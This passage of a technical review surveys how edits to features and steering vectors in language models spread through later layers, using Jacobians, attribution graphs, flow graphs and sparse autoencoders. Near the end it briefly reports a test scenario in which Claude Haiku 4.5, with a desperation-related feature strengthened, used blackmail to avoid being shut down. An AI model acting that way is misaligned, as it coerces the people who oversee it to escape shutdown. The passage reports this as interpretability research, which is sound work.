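| 5 | 191 in layer 6 | 62 |
| 11 | 223 in layer 12 | 145 |
| 15 | 279 in layer 16 | 336 |

Ablating one feature in layer 0 noticeably changes over 4% of the features in each of the next five layers and more than 1% of those in the last. From layer 15, the number rises. The study's totals for the four source layers add up to 164,872, about three times the headline figure, so these numbers are more reliable for comparing distances than for counting all edges.

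Kendiukhov calls 80% of the edges "inhibitory", meaning that ablating the source lowers the target. So in most cases the source had been supporting the target, which is nearly the opposite of what the word suggests. In a second model, scGPT, 65.5% of edges were inhibitory in this sense. Effects from scGPT's layer 0 stayed about the same until layer 6 and then declined gradually.

Choosing well-labelled features could have skewed these figures. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 layer 5 features that were active often enough to test, and measured their effects in layers 6, 11 and 17. Of the 1,393,850 edges it found, 49.8% ended in layer 6 (about 171 per source feature), 31.8% in layer 11 (about 109) and 18.4% in layer 17 (about 63). The labelled features in layer 5 had averaged 191 edges in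 layer 6 and 62 in layer 17, so the average number of edges per feature hardly depended on the labels.

The number of edges varied widely around these averages, though. Half of the features had fewer than 284 edges and eight had none, while 72 had more than 1,000. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological label, so the earlier selection would have missed them. The exhaustive trace used only 20 cells per feature, and some of its weaker edges might disappear with a larger sample.

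These ablations also test the first-order forecast's assumption that the effects of several edits add up. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three features, singly and together, and measured the results in layer 17. On average, ablating two features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had about 59%. The joint effect was larger than the sum in only seven of 5,000 cases where a target responded. Thresholds would produce this pattern, because if ablating one feature already brings a target to zero, ablating another that supports the same target can't lower it further.

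Sinii and colleagues measured whether the change made by their trained vectors keeps its direction as it travels through language models. They compared the shift in each token's state with the average shift over many tokens. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 in the layer straight after the edit. It then fell, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was lowest in the middle layers.

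At a cosine of 0.3, the part of a token's shift perpendicular to the average is about three times as long as the part along it. So even though the stream carries the same αd for every token, most of the change in some layers can depend on the token and its context. The shifts were also almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those later layers, so an early edit that improves mathematics doesn't simply turn into the later edit that does the same.

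### How effects depend on depth

Editing the same token can change a model's output at one layer and have little or no effect at another. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models questions such as what month comes two months after January. They moved either the starting month's token vector toward the average vector for a different month, or the prompt's last token vector toward the average vector for a different answer. They then measured how far the logits shifted from the old answer to the new one.

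Edits to the starting month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and edits to the last token worked in the last third, with a sharp switch between them. The same happened with edits to the number of months, and in similar tasks with weekdays and clock times. A natural explanation is that once attention heads have copied the month to the last token, changing the original no longer affects the answer. In a 32-layer model, an edit to a word in the prompt might therefore have no effect at layer 25, even if that word's vector still clearly represents the feature.

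An edit in the last layer acts directly on the logits because no later layers process it. Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Vectors in all the earlier layers shifted the final state in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another, but the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to those directions.

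In Geneformer, the direction of the effect also varied with depth. Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells and multiplied their values by 5 in immature ones. The three features in layer 17, the last layer, moved the model's output toward mature cells every time. The four in layer 11 did so in only 26% of cells on average, and the five in layer 0 in 34%. Amplifying a feature associated with maturity can therefore push the output away from mature cells. But the shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 in cosine similarity, and three features are little evidence for a rule about the last layer.

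### Predicting later layers from natural text

A cheaper way to link two layers is to record the activations of both on ordinary text and fit an affine map, which multiplies the earlier vector by a matrix A and adds a constant:

h_later ≈ A h_earlier + c

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted such maps on 500,000 tokens for Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The maps explained a large share of the variation in the later layers, though less as the layers got further apart. The researchers trained SAEs on only the part of each layer that the maps couldn't predict from an earlier one, and suggested that the maps could also show how a linear intervention appears in the next layer.

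On that reading, an edit αd would change the later layer by αAd. But a map that fits natural text well can still predict this change incorrectly. Suppose features x and y always have the same value in ordinary text, and a later feature u copies x and ignores y. A regression that favours small weights, like the one in *ReSAE*, would give roughly u = 0.5x + 0.5y, which fits almost perfectly. It would predict that ablating either feature halves u, when in fact ablating x removes u and ablating y has no effect on it. An edit can change one feature without the other, and a fit to text where the two always match gives no information about the result.

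The map also uses one matrix for all contexts. In the example with a, b and c, the slope of c was 2 in one context and 0 in another, and a single matrix can't match both. The Jacobian avoids both problems for small edits because it is computed from the model itself at the state being edited.

Poduval and colleagues also found a case, like the transcoders above, in which closer reconstruction didn't mean better predictions. Their SAEs for Pythia reconstructed less of the activations' variance than ordinary SAEs did. But the model's next-token predictions worsened less with their SAEs than with ordinary ones when reconstructions replaced the original activations in four layers, with each reconstruction computed from unaltered activations.

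They also tested whether the damage from replacing several layers adds up. With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers at once raised the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate increases. The sum predicted the combined increase better for the new SAEs, as long as they used at least 80 active features per token. As with the joint ablations in Geneformer, adding the separate effects overestimated the combined one.

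### Flat regions and sudden jumps

A language model has many thousands of thresholds, rather than the single one in the worked example, and their combined effect can be flat over a wide range and then change quickly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. They took the last token's vector after the first layer, moved it in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, and recorded the final state at each step.

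When the activation was moved gradually from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then barely changed again. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost none. Researchers call the flat areas stable regions or activation plateaus. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of MLP units switched sign, but the output typically jumped only once. This suggests that a neuron crossing its threshold usually doesn't spoil a forecast, and that forecasts fail when many small changes combine.

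Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump in the output steeper. The plateaus largely remained when they froze the attention outputs, but disappeared entirely when they froze the MLP outputs. A version of the model without normalisation behaved almost identically to the original. The MLP Jacobians were largest where the output jumped.

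The slope inside a plateau is close to zero, so it doesn't predict the jump beyond the plateau. The first-order forecast fails here as it did with b = 6, except that many layers together produce the flat stretch. The residual stream still carries the added vector, so if the final state changes only slightly, later layers have written something that partly offsets the vector. The small change doesn't show whether they do so in response to the edit.

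Plateaus would matter less for steering if edits along feature directions left them easily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating the state in an early layer toward various directions, keeping its length fixed, and measuring the change in the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they found the angle at which this change passed a set threshold. They did the same for mixtures of two directions and described the results with an exponent p. After adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, p = 2 means that a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as either direction alone, and p > 2 means that the mixture needs a larger rotation.

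The average p was 2.42 for difference-in-means vectors and 2.28 for SAE decoder directions. It was 2.03 for both random directions and the directions of greatest variance in the activations (principal components). The result for difference-in-means vectors held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had earlier described the Gemma family as an exception to their pattern. The SAE result is based on 33 very active features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

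The difference is consistent but small in practice. An even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction by their formula, which is about 4% further for p = 2.28. Feature directions also have plateaus. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that networks suppress interference while letting real features through, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as a general tendency to pull unusual states back toward normal ones.

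### Steering with local slopes

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, built a steering method on the Jacobians of single layers. It uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering for guiding a system whose next state is a linear function of its current one. Let v_k be the difference-in-means direction in layer k, scaled to length 1, h_k the last token's vector, and β_k a target for its value along v_k. The method adds

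(β_k − v_k · h_k) K_k v_k

in each layer. Without the matrix K_k, this would be the clamping formula from above, applied in every layer. K_k adjusts each push for what later layers will do with it. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backward through the Jacobians, weighing the size of the pushes against the remaining distance from the targets.

Recomputing the Jacobians for every new token would be slow, so the method computes K_k once, from the Jacobians at an average state, and reuses it. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one input to the next. In a comparison of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 reached about 0.8 in early and late layers for unrelated prompts and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

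These scores compare the directions in which each Jacobian's output is strongest, but not the inputs that produce that output. A pair of Jacobians could therefore score 1 and still turn the same edit into different changes.

Small differences between layers can also compound. A change that shrinks by 10% in each of 20 layers ends up at 12% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% in each ends up almost seven times as large. Layers can therefore look nearly linear one at a time while the whole network has plateaus and jumps. The control method partly avoids this problem by measuring the actual state again in each layer and correcting the error there, instead of relying on one forecast made at the start.

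Skifstad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far the state can stray from its target. The limit includes an error term that grows with the square of the deviation, as in the first-order forecast. It held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. They estimated its constants from the largest errors in sampled runs, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new inputs.

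To see what the Jacobians add, one can compare the method with a simpler controller that the researchers built, which pursues the same targets without them. The percentages of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts, averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | Unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
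| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The Jacobians helped in all four models, though only slightly in the largest. In the other three, the text was also a little less fluent than the simpler controller's, measured by how well a separate language model could predict it, so some of the advantage may come from steering harder. On a truthfulness test, the method with Jacobians raised Qwen-2.5-14B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 53.2 to 76.3, while the simpler controller raised it to 61.5. But the method with Jacobians also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.8 to 71.7, compared with 75.9 under the simpler controller. On Llama-3-8B, the two controllers had almost the same truthfulness scores, at 63.6 and 63.0.

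## Finding which later features an edit will reach

Running a model with and without an edit shows exactly which later features changed, but only for that edit and that text. With one dictionary of about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers, Gemma 2 2B has over 400,000 features someone might edit. A map of the connections between features in different layers would narrow the search. Some maps compare only the feature directions in the dictionaries, while others follow the model's computation on a particular prompt.

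### Matching features by direction

The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so an edit along d has a good chance of showing up in a later feature with nearly the same direction. Laptev and colleagues use this to link features from separately trained SAEs. They match each feature to the one in another dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This requires no text or model runs, and several features can share the same match.

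They work backward. Starting from a feature in the residual stream after some layer, they look for its best match in three places: the stream entering the layer, the output of the layer's attention and the output of its MLP. The three similarities suggest where the feature came from:

- It was carried over if only the match in the incoming stream is close.
- It was processed if the incoming stream has a close match and attention or the MLP has one too.
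- It is newly formed if attention or the MLP has a close match and the incoming stream has none.
- If nothing is close, matching can't explain the feature.

How close two features must be to count as a match varies by layer. Matching distant layers directly works poorly because features change from layer to layer, so Laptev and colleagues match neighbouring layers and join these matches into a flow graph.

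One of their graphs starts from a particle physics feature in layer 24. Tracing it back to the first six layers leads to features about experiments and particle physics in general. In layer 7, the closest match is an MLP feature about datasets and measurement, with a similarity of 0.82, while the best match in the incoming stream has only 0.30. In layer 17, an MLP feature about gauge theories joins the graph with a similarity of 0.79, and the features from there on are more theoretical. Laptev and colleagues class the layer 7 feature as processed, but its similarity to the incoming stream is so low that it could as easily count as newly formed, depending on the threshold.

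They also checked whether matched features are active at the same time. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code), picked five random tokens per sample, and recorded which of each active feature's three matches were also active. Similarity tended to go with activity. For example, features whose only active match was in the MLP usually had a high similarity to that match and a low similarity to the one in the incoming stream. But the largest group of features had no active match, and which matches were active could vary between tokens for the same feature. A link in a flow graph therefore shows a possible route, which may not be active on a given text.

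### Removing a feature's predecessor

If a link is causal, ablating the earlier feature should switch off the later one. Laptev and colleagues tested this in layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, on five tokens from each of 35 web texts. They sampled up to 25 active features per layer and token, ablated the earlier features matched to them, and checked whether each sampled feature was still active at the end of its layer.

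Ablating the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than ablating a random one of the five closest, so ranking by cosine similarity helps predict which match has a causal effect. Predecessors in the residual stream mattered most. Removing one of several active predecessors lowered a feature's activation less than removing a sole predecessor did, and in most cases the feature switched off only once all of them were removed. In many cases, a feature with none of its matches active was about as likely to stay active as to switch off. When it stayed active, it must have had other inputs that matching missed.

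Laptev and colleagues didn't ablate unrelated features of similar strength, so their test doesn't show how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause. The test also covers only one layer at a time, while a flow graph may chain twenty links. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten would hold about 11% of the time.

### Steering matched features in many layers

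Laptev and colleagues then used flow graphs to choose what to edit. To suppress scientific topics, they picked ten features by their labels, one in layer 3 and the others in layers 18 to 24. They built flow graphs from these and kept the related features they found in other layers. Gemma 2 2B then continued a sentence about the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini graded the text for scientific content and coherence. The overall score was

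(1 − topic score) × coherence

Laptev and colleagues compared editing the initial ten features with editing the graph's features, either in one layer or cumulatively in every layer up to a chosen one. Both ways of using the graph beat the initial set at different strengths, and the cumulative edit did best. The results also depended less on choosing the right strength. They suggest that several small changes disturb the model's state less than one large change.

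The graph also adds features to the initial ten, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right features from the effect of editing more of them. The test used only one prompt and one topic.

The experiments on promoting a topic started from single features in layer 12 for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and the model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens. Adding the matched directions in several layers usually made the topic stronger than editing one layer, but it could also make the text less coherent. Some runs kept the strength constant across layers, and others reduced it with depth, by about 5% per layer in one version.

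Double-counting, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, may explain this drawback. Later layers may respond to the first addition by writing more of the same feature, so adding it again in each layer counts part of its effect twice. Ablation avoids this because, like any clamp, it sets the feature to a fixed value and so makes up only the difference that remains. That could be why spreading the edit over many layers worked better for suppressing a topic than for promoting one.

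Flow graphs can also help identify a better layer to edit. Laptev and colleagues tried to promote the topic of research methodology, starting from ten features in layers 12 to 25. They got the best results by editing related features in layer 5, which they found using the graph. They had not tuned the steering strengths properly, so this result is only suggestive.

They also use the graphs to explain unexpected results of steering. Chalnev and colleagues had found that strongly steering a layer 12 feature for London made Gemma 2 2B write about fashion, design and exhibitions. In the flow graph, the feature's predecessors in the first half of the model are about fashion, and a feature for conferences follows in layer 17. Within a forward pass, an edit in layer 12 can't affect earlier layers, so only the later part of the graph shows features the edit could reach. The predecessors may show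 that the London direction itself is partly about fashion.

### Co-activation and shared dictionaries

Another way to link features in two layers is to measure how often they are active on the same tokens. This method needs a lot of text and, like the affine maps between layers discussed above, can't distinguish a causal link from two features merely occurring together.

Co-activation can still reveal relationships between features that their directions do not. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which co-activation statistics separated groups of features for colours, days and temperatures, but decoder similarity did not. The experiments grouped related features and did not measure the effects of edits.

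With a dictionary shared across layers, there is no need to match features between them. A multi-layer SAE is a single SAE trained on the residual streams of all layers, so each feature has the same direction in every layer. A crosscoder computes one value per feature from several layers together but gives the feature a separate decoder direction in each, so the same feature can change direction with depth. According to Shi and colleagues, the original crosscoder report found features with substantial decoder directions in most layers. This is consistent with models storing some features across several layers at once, but doesn't establish it.

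A crosscoder learns features from ordinary runs, in which the whole model produces them. Adding only a feature's layer 10 direction may not make layers 11 onward produce its directions there.

### Connections through the weights

An earlier feature can activate a later one if the later feature's encoder responds to what the earlier feature writes. For example, a feature for Dallas can activate a feature for Texas even if their decoder directions are unrelated, so comparing those directions would miss the connection.

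Transcoders make this easy to compute. If an earlier feature i has value z_i and decoder direction d_i, and a later feature j has encoder row w_j, then i contributes

z_i (w_j · d_i)

to j's input through the residual stream, leaving out normalisation. With a value of 4 and a dot product of 0.5, it adds 2 to the sum that j compares with its threshold. The same calculation for SAE features would leave out whatever the MLPs between them do. Transcoder features stand in for the MLPs' computation, so the MLPs' contributions appear as further connections between features.

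The dot product w_j · d_i is the same for every prompt, and researchers call it a virtual weight. It's a poor guide by itself, because with millions of features, many pairs overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights in an 18-layer research model. Even among the very largest, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They therefore multiply each weight by a measure of co-activation:

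(w_j · d_i) · E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

where E is the average over ordinary text. They call the result TWERA, for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Ranking connections by TWERA removes many that make no sense, but it can also put a tiny weight near the top because two features often occur together. It handles inhibition badly as well. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, and their connection almost disappears from the ranking.

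Steering adds a further problem because an edit can activate a feature in text where it would never normally occur. An accidental overlap between features that has no effect in ordinary text could then have one.

### Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

Marks and colleagues introduced an early causal map of this kind, the sparse feature circuit, in 2024. Its nodes are SAE features and the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and the graph shows their estimated effects on one another and on the model's output. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the circuits depended on information that the features didn't capture.

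Marks and colleagues used such a circuit to repair a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person read the labels of the 67 features in the circuit for Pythia-70M and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group the classifier had been least accurate on rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while ablating 55 random features left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised accuracy on the worst group from 18.2% to 50.0%. A circuit can therefore help someone choose edits even if they can't use it to predict the exact effects, at least when they know which cue to remove.

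Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the SAEs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the paths in the graph. On one prompt about Copenhagen, a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In place of that chain, the cross-layer graph had only features in layer 1. But if the real model passes the information from layer to layer, the shorter graph doesn't show the places where an edit could break the chain.

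An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another on a particular prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the model once and then hold two things at the values from that run:

- the attention weights, so that each head copies a fixed mixture of the earlier tokens' vectors
- the divisors in the normalisation steps, so that normalising only multiplies a vector by constants

With these fixed and transcoder features in place of the MLPs, everything between two features is linear. The input to each feature is then simply the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's token embeddings and the errors. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, the contribution is

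A(s→t) = z_s · (sum over all linear paths from s's decoder directions to t's encoder row)

where each path runs straight along the stream or through attention heads. Like the first-order forecast above, this uses slopes at the unedited state, but the slopes leave out any change in attention or normalisation. The same calculation works for any vector in the stream, so one could also use it to forecast where a steering vector αd will arrive.

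The errors are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions. Including them makes the graph reproduce the model's output on the unedited prompt exactly. But the errors have no inputs in the graph, so they stay fixed under any edit, whereas that part of the computation may change in the real model. In the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence traced from the prompt to the output bypassed the error nodes, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders.

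To estimate effects over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every contribution, scale each feature's incoming contributions to add up to 1, and multiply the scaled values along each path. If a Dallas feature provides half of a Texas feature's input, and the Texas feature provides 40% of the input to a feature for saying "Austin", the path has an influence of 0.2. Adding up the influence of every path from one feature to another gives the first feature's total influence on the second. Because this method uses absolute values, it shows how much the first feature matters to the second but not whether it raises or lowers the second.

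Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for building these graphs on open models. The library can also set transcoder features to arbitrary values, so users can test a graph's predictions by making the edit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds the same type of graph for models that take images as well as text.

### Changing Texas to California

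In the best-known demonstration, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

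The graph predicts which features should react to an edit and which should not. To test this, the researchers first grouped and labeled related features, then set whole groups to negative multiples of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged.

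They then found features for California by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that weren't US states needed larger edits. So the Texas features causally affect which capital the model names.

How far an edit reaches also depends on the token where it is made. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", trying this edit at one token at a time. The edit changed the probabilities for the last word only when they made it at the line break.

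Graphs are less reliable for predicting the model's exact output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. When they suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed which features handle the last digit, but not which digit would replace it.

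These examples are successes the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How well the predicted effects match

Part of the agreement between graphs and edits is automatic. When Ameisen and colleagues test an edit, they keep the attention weights at their original values and fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, except for the change made by the edit. The response of a feature that reads from the stream at that layer must then match the graph, because the experiment leaves only the connections in the graph. The effects on features after that layer and on the output are the informative part of the test. In the Dallas example, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

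Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers as the end point and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. Their examples are therefore better evidence that a connection exists than of how strong it is.

For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared each later feature's relative change with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or a small predicted influence and a large effect. This result is useful for listing later features to check after an edit. Because the test used absolute changes, it doesn't show whether those features will go up or down.

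They also made the same edits in the real model and in the version with transcoders and frozen parts, and compared the whole pattern of changes in each. One layer after the edit, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the real change. Even a perfectly scaled prediction with that cosine similarity would have an error of 0.36, so most of the error came from the direction of the predicted change, and its size was about right.

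The errors compounded over more layers. The predicted direction got gradually worse, and the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the size errors, because it no longer adjusts when an edit lengthens a vector.

*DifFRACT* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, after comparing the influence in attribution graphs with the effects of real ablations. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence, in the low to medium range, could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. Someone using such a graph to choose a steering strength would still have to measure the effect.

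### What freezing attention hides

Because an attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, it shows what information moves between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Language models continue with "Sally" because attention heads attend to the word after the earlier "Aunt" and copy it. The graph shows only a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it would miss the effect of an edit to the model's representation of the final "Aunt" that makes the heads attend elsewhere.

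Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Their graph attributed the model's answer, B, to features on the letter B. It didn't show how the model recognised the right answer, because that part of the computation determined which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the graph leaves this out. They say that their graphs were essentially useless in many such cases.

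Their tests couldn't measure how much this matters, because they also froze attention in the real model. The correlation of 0.72 and the cosine similarity of 0.8 therefore leave out the changes in attention that an edit can cause in ordinary steering. Attention weights mattered little in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described above, but those experiments edited every token in the same way.

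Later work has started to fill this gap. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, listed circuit tracing with attention among its April 2026 updates.

### Features that were inactive before the edit

A standard attribution graph contains only features that are active on the unedited prompt. This keeps it manageable, but an edit can also switch on features that were off. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so don't appear in the graph. An edit that removed the suppression could switch them on, and the graph would not show that this could happen.

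*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often ablating one feature changes which features are active in the next layer. It covers TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features at each token, using five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, with each pair covering two neighbouring layers. The set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off made up 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

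Many of the newly active features had been very close to the cutoff. When a feature's score rises just above the cutoff, its value jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff, even if the score has barely moved. A graph that keeps the original selection predicts no change for such a feature. Li therefore added the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selected the top k again. For the SAEs of layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

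Li turned both sets of predicted feature values back into activations, inserted them into the model, and checked how well they predicted the edit's effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The standard graph predicted this effect more accurately, even though it had predicted the feature values less accurately. Features switching on and off added up to a larger change than the one that actually occurred in the model.

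Some of the later features that an edit seems to reach therefore appear only because of the SAE's cutoff. With a ReLU SAE, where a feature's value rises smoothly from zero, features that switched on or off made up only about 5% of the change. So the same edit in the same model could give quite different lists of affected features with different SAEs. Comparing the features' scores before the SAE applies its cutoff would avoid most of these jumps between on and off.

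Li also found that rerunning the model was faster than predicting with the new method, at least for the numbers of edits tested. Someone testing a few edits on a known prompt therefore has little reason to predict their effects on the next layer. A map is more useful for choosing among many candidate features.

### Choosing a feature by what it connects to

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether downstream connections help with that choice. The researchers began with two features that respond to the word "green" and directly promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

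The two features have different connections to later layers. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. The researchers guessed from these connections that the second feature would matter for a question about such codes. They tested this by asking for the code for green, and suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

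To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be the right one, with different information about them. The score is the right feature's position in the ranking, scaled so that first place is 0, last place is 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average:

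| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features, ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given only the usual example texts. This is a problem for the common practice of using labels to choose which features to steer, because the labels usually come from such texts. Adding the promoted tokens hardly helped, but adding downstream features improved the score by 0.076.

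The improvement of 0.076 is still small, and it was measured on only ten groups of features, though Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders. If the groups count equally, the whole gain could come from a single group in which the right feature moved from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

The researchers also tried the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the candidates led to features about discussing desperation, and only one led to features about acting on it. In a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, strengthening that feature made it do so, while strengthening any of the others did not.

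## Forecasting the effects of an edit before making it

Someone steering a model toward a topic may have dozens of candidate features to test, each at several strengths on many prompts. A forecast that ranks the candidates roughly correctly would make most of those tests unnecessary, even if it got the exact effects wrong. The first-order forecast described above applies to one prompt at a time, but researchers have also looked for forecasts that hold across prompts.

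### Learning from 50,000 edits

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) trained a linear map to predict how a steering vector changes the text a model writes. They used this map to build a steering method called SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS).

To measure the effect of one vector, they added it in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had the model continue a short prompt many times. They ran these texts through the model up to layer 12, applied an SAE with 16,384 features, and averaged each feature's value over all tokens. They then subtracted the same averages for unsteered text to get a vector y, which lists the change in each feature.

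These changes can be quite different from the edit. One feature is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, and the month feature wasn't among the ten features that rose most. Adding the direction of a feature for "say" raised a feature for "hello". So the direction that represents months in the model's state may not be the one that makes it write about months.

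The map has the form

ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector, M is a matrix with one column for each of the SAE's features, b is a constant vector, and ŷ is the forecast of y. Chalnev and colleagues fitted M and b to the measured effects of 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE for the same layer. They added each vector at the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. If they generated as much text for each vector as they did for the smaller SAE's own features (896 continuations of 32 tokens), the training data came to over 1.4 billion tokens.

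They then used the map backwards, to design a vector that raises a chosen feature j. The predicted effect on j is x · M_j + b_j, where M_j is column j of the matrix. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along M_j has the largest predicted effect. Chalnev and colleagues use

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length 1. The constant b is the part of the forecast that doesn't depend on the vector's direction. Its largest entries belong to features that are active on much of any text, along with some for the start-of-text marker and for repeated patterns. Subtracting Mb should steer the model away from these general side effects.

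The formula does not constrain the other features. Using the pseudoinverse of M instead, which gives the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature j alone, steered much worse. The researchers think the simpler formula works because of how they set the strengths. A vector that disturbs many features raises the loss quickly, so it received a low strength and its recorded effects were small. M_j therefore already favours directions that increase feature j without raising the loss much.

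They tested the designed vectors on nine topics, such as weddings, anger and London. Gemma continued the words "I think" 256 times for each setting, and GPT-4o-mini rated the texts for topic and coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average over topics of the best score at any strength:

| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
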